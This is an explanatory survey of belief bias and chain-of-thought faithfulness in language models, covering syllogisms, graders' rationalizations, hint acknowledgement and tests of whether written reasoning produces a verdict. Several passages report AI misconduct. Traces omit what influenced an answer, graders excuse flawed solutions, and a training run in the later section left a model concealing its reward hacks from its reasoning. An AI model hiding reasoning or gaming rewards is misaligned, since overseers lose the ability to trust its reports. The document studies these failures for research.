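The first three steps are right. The fourth is wrong because the question was whether the conclusion follows, not whether the argument proves it. The same confusion can make a model accept an invalid argument, such as the one about roses, because all three of its sentences are true.

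The mistake of requiring true premises would be easy to distinguish from a reaction to the conclusion. The argument "All fish are mammals. All whales are fish. Therefore all whales are mammals" is valid, with two false premises and a true conclusion. A model that judges by the conclusion will accept it, and one that requires true premises will reject it.

No one seems to have published a complete trace of a model arguing for the believable answer. The closest evidence is a remark by Nguyen and colleagues that some older Japanese models kept writing about factual mismatches until they ran out of tokens. Those models never went on to call the argument invalid. Only "yes" counted as correct in that test, so an unfinished reply would have scored the same as a "no". Some of the older models' errors that look like belief bias may therefore be unfinished replies.

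### Deriving the conclusion and then withdrawing it

In the errors described so far, belief affects the written steps. It could also affect only the final verdict, the second factor in the formula. With the dolphin argument, the chain would look like this:

1. Dolphins have fins.
2. Everything with fins lives in the desert.
3. So dolphins live in the desert.
4. But dolphins live in the sea.
5. So the conclusion is false and the argument is invalid.

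By step 3 the model has proved the conclusion from the premises. Step 4 is true but irrelevant.

No published syllogism trace appears to show this form, though it is logically possible. In the closest case, the trace from the ordering experiment, Qwen3-32B derived that Indiana ranked above Florida but then gave the opposite verdict without writing a reason. The way the researchers asked for the verdict may have caused the reversal.

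This form would be the easiest to search for in a large set of traces, because a program could pick out traces that present the argument's conclusion as derived and then end in "invalid".

### Telling rationalization from an honest slip

The same text can result from a rationalization, in which the model justifies an answer it had already reached, or from an honest slip, a logical error that happens to lead to the believable answer.

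One way to separate them is to keep the form of the argument and change its content. The argument about cows has the form "All A are B. Some B are not C. Therefore no C are A." Here is the same form with a false conclusion:

> All dogs are animals.
> Some animals are not pets.
> Therefore no pets are dogs.

If the model that accepted the first argument also accepts this one, it probably misreads "some are not" as "no" whatever the topic, and its verdict on cows matched the believable answer by coincidence. If it rejects this one, the content must have affected its verdict on cows. A single pair could still give a misleading result, so the test would need many pairs.

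Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi found both patterns in their experiment on ten models. After reasoning in writing, Gemma3-12B accepted invalid arguments equally often whether or not their conclusions were believable, as we would expect if its errors were ordinary reasoning mistakes. Qwen2.5-32B accepted invalid arguments only when their conclusions were believable. Ordinary mistakes alone are unlikely to explain this result unless the arguments with believable conclusions also differed in logical form from those with unbelievable ones.

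Even a clear effect of content doesn't prove rationalization. The model may have mistakenly used the fact that birds are not mammals as a premise, which would be an error caused by knowledge, not a defence of a verdict reached in advance. The early verdict in the cow trace suggests such a defence, but the wording alone isn't conclusive, since a model may open with "a classic example" simply because many textbook explanations do.

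### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A much larger study of how models treat bad reasoning for a right answer comes from mathematics. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had reasoning models grade 1,001 solutions that all end in the expected answer but contain a flaw. They created the flaws in four ways:

- They had a model write a circular solution that asserts the answer in learned-sounding language.
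- They deleted a fact from the question that the solution relies on.
- They put the steps of the solution in random order.
- They removed an essential step.

Nine models, set to high reasoning effort, graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The instructions included low-graded examples of scrambled solutions and solutions with invented premises.

All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but far fewer of those that ended in the right one.

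| Grader | Flawed solutions with the right answer caught (%) |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 |
| 195 people, easier problems only | 74.5 |

The first version of the paper covered six models, of which GPT-5.4 scored lowest, at 48%. The people solved 80.8% of their problems, so they were only about 6 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving. They spent less time on grading than on solving, whereas the models wrote more tokens when grading these solutions. The extra reasoning evidently didn't ensure that the models checked every step.

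Sun and colleagues looked for the reason in the graders' traces, or in summaries of the traces when the developer hides them. Some graders worked out the answer themselves and compared it with the student's. This works well for catching wrong answers but can't catch a flaw that leaves the answer right. Others went through the student's steps one by one. Graders of either kind could miss a flaw completely, which Sun and colleagues call "blind endorsement", or notice something odd and invent an excuse for it, which they call "forced rationalization".

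The researchers labelled 100 traces by hand. The grader penalized the flaw in 65, missed it in 23 and excused it in 12, so it had detected something wrong in about a third of the cases where it did not penalize the flaw. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the full set of traces and agreed with the human labels only about three quarters of the time.

In one excused case, the problem describes a cyclist who stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end. The student's solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap, wrote that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally", and gave full marks.

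Another published example is less convincing. A student has to find how many of 60 toy vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution relies on invented principles, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that wasn't in the solution. But the student also wrote that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is a real check of the answer, so full marks are generous but not absurd.

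To test whether the right answer was influencing the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to "incorrect", depending on the model. Replacing only the model's internal activations for the answer had a similar effect.

The final answer therefore strongly affects these verdicts, but a wrong answer is also a legitimate reason to reject a solution. In one example, the researchers changed a coefficient in an algebra answer from 21 to 22. GPT-OSS-20B then correctly rejected the solution because of the coefficient, but the published excerpt still contains no objection to the original flaw, the empty reasoning.

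### How far the comparison with syllogisms goes

A flawed solution with a right answer resembles an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. In both tasks the model has to judge whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, but it also has separate grounds for thinking the conclusion correct. If it checks the conclusion instead of the reasoning, it will accept flawed reasoning. R1 filled the gap in the cycling solution much as the unnamed model filled the gap in the argument about cows.

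However, any competent reader can supply the missing subtraction in the cycling problem, because the question states the 15 miles. The premises about cows don't imply that birds are not mammals, so no missing step would make that argument valid. R1 was too lenient about a poor explanation of a correct result, while the other model accepted a conclusion that does not follow.

In some of the maths problems, the researchers deleted a fact from the question. The solutions to these problems are the most like an invalid syllogism, because the answer no longer follows from what the question states. The three larger open-weight models caught more of these than of the solutions with scrambled or missing steps.

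| Flaw caught (%) | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 88.3 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Fact missing from the question | 63.0 | 68.2 | 73.2 |
| Steps in random order | 17.2 | 22.8 | 50.0 |
| Essential step missing | 13.7 | 41.1 | 37.5 |

Much of the poor overall performance therefore comes from flaws that have no close counterpart in a two-premise argument. Some of it may come from grading presentation leniently. In a trace about a scrambled solution, GPT-5.4 remarked on the order of the steps but decided this was not a real logical flaw. A simple classifier trained on GPT-OSS-20B's activations identified 84% of the scrambled solutions as flawed, although the model itself caught only 22.8%. The model may have represented the disorder internally without lowering the grade for it.

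The source of the belief differs too. In the maths task, the model can work out the right answer from the question, but in a syllogism the belief comes from what the model learned about cows and birds in training, which the task requires it to set aside.

Finally, the maths study doesn't cover the half of belief bias in which valid arguments are rejected because their conclusions are unbelievable. The equivalent in maths would be a solution with sound reasoning and a wrong answer, but sound steps from the facts in the question can't lead to a wrong answer. The study therefore doesn't help explain why Qwen3-32B, after reasoning in writing, still rejected valid arguments whose conclusions were absurd.

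## Does the written reasoning produce the verdict?

A trace can contain a flawless derivation even if the verdict was settled before the model began writing. Given the tomato argument from the first section, one model might reach "valid" by working through the two premises. Another might be biased towards "valid" from the start, because it tends to accept arguments, and then write exactly the same lines. Reasoning that appears before a verdict therefore may not have produced it.

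To test whether the written reasoning produces the answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too. They can ask for the answer before the reasoning, cut the reasoning short, put a mistake in it, or ask two questions that can't have the same answer.

### Asking for the answer first

The simplest test compares a model's direct answer with the answer it gives after reasoning. If the two always match, the reasoning may only be a justification for a verdict the model had already reached.

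Bertolazzi and colleagues' results provide a rough version of this test. Written reasoning raised their ten models' average accuracy on conflict items by 20 points, so at least a fifth of those verdicts must have changed. For Qwen2.5-14B, at least 61% of the verdicts on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions changed. If the reasoning had only defended the verdict a model gives without it, none would have changed. The prompt's wording also changed, and GPT-4o's results on the Japanese syllogisms showed that wording alone can matter, but most of the improvement probably came from the reasoning.

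The errors that remain after reasoning are harder to classify, because the published totals don't show whether the model got the same arguments wrong when it answered directly. Qwen3-32B wrongly rejected 9 of the 87 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions when it answered directly, and 11 after reasoning. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would share about one argument. If they shared seven or eight, the model was probably often keeping its first verdict and writing reasoning to support it, unless those arguments were difficult for some other reason, such as involving a category that might be empty.

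### Cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of reasoning for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

In the first test, the researchers cut off each chain of reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the chain made no difference to that answer.

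In the second test, the researchers replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake and had the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those people own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The model used the wrong number from the reasoning even though the question still gave 24%.

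The table shows five of the eight sets. The two middle columns show roughly how often the answer changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without → with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
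| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

On the easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer no matter how its reasoning was changed. Its algebra answers depended much more on the reasoning. On the logic questions, which are the closest to syllogisms, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

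Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the model was just using the extra text as time to compute. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the tasks.

Both tests have limits. If an answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut, the model may have solved the problem correctly before writing anything. A reasoning model may also detect and correct an inserted mistake, in which case the unchanged answer would show that it had read the reasoning carefully.

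### Two points where belief can act

Belief can distort the reasoning a model writes or the answer it then gives, the two factors in the previous section's formula. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures each effect separately. To estimate a model's belief, the study uses the probability it gives each option when it answers directly. The strength of the belief depends on how concentrated those probabilities are, measured by their entropy:

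entropy = −(1 / log n) × Σ p log p

Here n is the number of options and p is the probability of each one. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it gives all the options equal probability. For a syllogism, a model that gave "invalid" a probability of 95% would have an entropy of 0.29, and one that gave it 60% would have an entropy of 0.97. Belief here means the model's first verdict on the argument, which may not match its background knowledge about the conclusion.

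The experiments used three small chat models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B), and the most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When Mistral-7B's belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, spent more of it explaining the favoured answer and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the model's original answer.

The researchers had four other language models vote on which answer each piece of reasoning supported. As Mistral-7B became more confidently wrong, its reasoning supported the wrong answer more often, while its tendency to follow its own reasoning stayed fairly stable. The errors therefore came mostly from the reasoning itself. If syllogisms work the same way, most belief-driven errors should resemble the trace about cows and birds, in which the reasoning supports the wrong verdict. Traces in which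 the model derives the conclusion and then withdraws it should be rarer.

Belief also affected the choice of answer. In another experiment, one model had to answer using reasoning written by a second model. The researchers chose cases where the reasoning supported an answer that conflicted with the first model's own direct answer. The table shows how often the first model followed the reasoning.

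| Questions | Writer → reader | Strong belief (%) | Medium (%) | Weak belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral → OLMo | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| Common sense | OLMo → Mistral | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Social situations | Mistral → OLMo | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Social situations | OLMo → Mistral | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

In every row, readers with stronger beliefs followed the reasoning less often. That isn't always a fault, because the other model's reasoning may have been wrong. Syllogisms would make a cleaner test, since one can check the reasoning without knowing anything about the subject.

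A model can also fail to follow its own reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) includes an example in which the model's reasoning points to option B, but the model answers D.

The study's results across tasks only partly fit its account, which implies that reasoning should help least on common-sense questions, where beliefs matter most. Mistral-7B did lose 2 points on those questions while gaining 13 on algebra, but OLMo 2 gained 14 points on the same common-sense questions. The study attributes such differences to Mistral-7B's stronger beliefs.

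### Questions that can't both have the same answer

Researchers can detect a rationalization without altering the reasoning by asking a pair of opposite questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) separately asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They removed ambiguous pairs so that answering "yes" to both or "no" to both would be a contradiction.

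In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it should have answered "yes" for the same reason, but it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and answered "no" again. It answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times.

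The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. To count a pair as a rationalization, the researchers required three things:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On all questions of that type, such as which of two books is longer, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

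| Model | Rationalized pairs (%) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 652 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 359 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | 316 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84 | 89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04 | 2 |

The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the same model with and without thinking. The rate fell from 89 pairs without thinking to 2 with it. Part of that fall may come from caution. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, the model gave no clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, it did so on only 6.5%, but its rate of rationalization was slightly higher. On some questions, it used the extra space to invent reasons for a "yes" or "no".

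Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the models chose an answer first. Changing the order of a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which could then produce the answer. In the typical model, about half of the rationalized pairs had inconsistent facts but the same argument, which could fit this explanation. But in 18%, only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. The researchers could also partly read a model's lean towards "yes" or "no" from its activations before it had written any reasoning.

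The rates don't carry over to belief bias because these are factual comparison questions rather than syllogisms. The models had to recall the facts themselves, whereas a syllogism states everything needed for the verdict. The bias was also towards a particular word, "yes" or "no", rather than a believable conclusion.

### Influences that the trace doesn't mention

Another approach is to plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main finding, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace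 is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' overall rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9%).

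These rates depend on who or what judges the cases. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more than they would have by chance. Still, reasoning models seem to mention such influences more often than ordinary chat models do, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found.

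*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that most of this research plants one known cue and measures one predefined behaviour. In a syllogism, the believability of the conclusion can serve as the cue, so nobody has to plant one. But a mention of believability is hard to interpret. A model might write that dolphins don't live in the desert and then correctly set that fact aside. R1 typically did something similar when a prompt contradicted what it had learned in training. A model might also be influenced by the fact without mentioning it.

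Training can make such silence more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presented Google's safety work on one of its newest models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for "reward hacks" was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

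*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that, during training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

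A developer who penalized a model for writing "this conclusion is absurd" might likewise get fewer such remarks but just as much belief bias. No developer is known to have done this with syllogisms. Still, plausibility may have influenced a verdict even if the trace never mentions it. At the end of Google's run, however, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so the traces were still of some use.

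### Does a syllogism need written steps?

Traces may deserve more trust than these results suggest. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, argues that a trace is better understood as a scratchpad than as a model's account of its own thinking. A model uses the scratchpad for tasks that demand planning or a lot of memory. If it can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, it has no correct answer to rationalize and must use the steps to find one.

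The 2023 results partly support this argument. The reasoning mattered most on algebra, where the model did badly without it. Lanham and colleagues also found that reasoning had less influence on the answer in easier versions of an addition task, and usually in larger, more capable models.

Even when a problem is hard, the written steps may not have produced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also studied problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which values of n a certain equation has whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking turned off, tried a single example for n = 2, found that it failed and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was correct, but the written steps didn't justify it. In a separate chat, the same model recognized the step as illogical. Such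 shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

A two-premise syllogism is short enough to solve without writing out the reasoning. The ten models tested by Bertolazzi and colleagues got 83% right on average when they answered directly, and Qwen3-32B got 91%. With only two possible verdicts, a model can also easily be right by luck, which is why the Putnam study left out yes/no questions. A syllogism is therefore an easy problem for a capable model, and on easy problems the written reasoning may contribute little to the verdict.

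Conflict items are different for weaker models. Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, evidently needed the written steps to correct its first verdict on most of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. How hard a syllogism is can thus depend on the model and on whether the conclusion is believable.

Rationalization matters most when a model's first verdict is confident and wrong. The model can solve the problem step by step but may not work through it that way. This could describe Qwen3-32B's remaining errors, since it can clearly do the logic.

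### How to run the tests on syllogisms

A good experiment would give a model the same logical form with different content. Much of the material already exists: each English syllogism in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* has a twin in which letters replace the real categories. Below is the dolphin argument from the previous section, preceded by a version with a believable conclusion:

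> Everything with fins lives in water. Dolphins have fins. Therefore dolphins live in water.

> Everything with fins lives in the desert. Dolphins have fins. Therefore dolphins live in the desert.

Both arguments are valid for the same reason, so a model should give them the same verdict, and its reasoning should affect both verdicts equally. The table shows the expected result of each test on the second argument.

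| Test | If the reasoning produces the verdict | If belief settled the verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer first | The verdict often changes after reasoning | The verdict stays at "invalid" |
| Cut the reasoning short | The verdict changes when the steps combine the premises | The verdict is the same from the first sentence |
| Insert a mistake | The verdict follows the mistake as often as for the first argument | The verdict follows only mistakes that lead to "invalid" |
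| Compare with the first argument | Both get the same verdict | Only the first is judged valid |

Inserting a mistake would probably be the most informative test. Researchers could take a model's correct reasoning for both arguments and change one step in each to read "only some things with fins are covered by the first premise". That change leads to the verdict "invalid", which fits belief for the desert argument and conflicts with it for the water argument. If the model followed the mistake 80% of the time for both arguments, its verdict would depend on the written steps and not on the content. If it followed the mistake 80% of the time for the desert argument and 30% for the water argument, belief would be affecting how it used the reasoning.

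The researchers should ask for the verdict immediately after the altered step. If the model could keep writing, it might correct the mistake more readily in one argument than in the other, and the test would then mix belief's effect on the written reasoning with its effect on the verdict. They should also run the test on the versions with letters, to see how often the model follows such a mistake when it has no relevant beliefs.

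Reversing the question, as in the comparison of places, would not work here. A model that relied on belief would answer "no" when asked whether the desert conclusion must be true if the premises are, and "yes" when asked whether it could be false. Both answers are wrong, but they don't contradict each other, so the test would miss the bias. It would only detect a preference for the word "yes" or "no".

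The matched arguments avoid this problem because different verdicts on arguments of the same form always contradict each other. The traces could then show whether the model had changed its standards between the two, for example by requiring true premises in the desert argument but not in the water argument. Such a change would resemble Gemini's inconsistent interpretations of "south of".

No published study appears to have run this set of tests on believable and unbelievable syllogisms. In the closest experiment, Russin and colleagues cut reasoning traces short on ordering problems. Longer reasoning usually raised accuracy on orderings that contradicted the facts, so the written steps helped produce many of the correct answers. But those problems had ten premises, which makes written steps more useful than they are for a syllogism.

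Outsiders could run the tests only on models whose traces they can see and edit, such as the open-weight Qwen3-32B.
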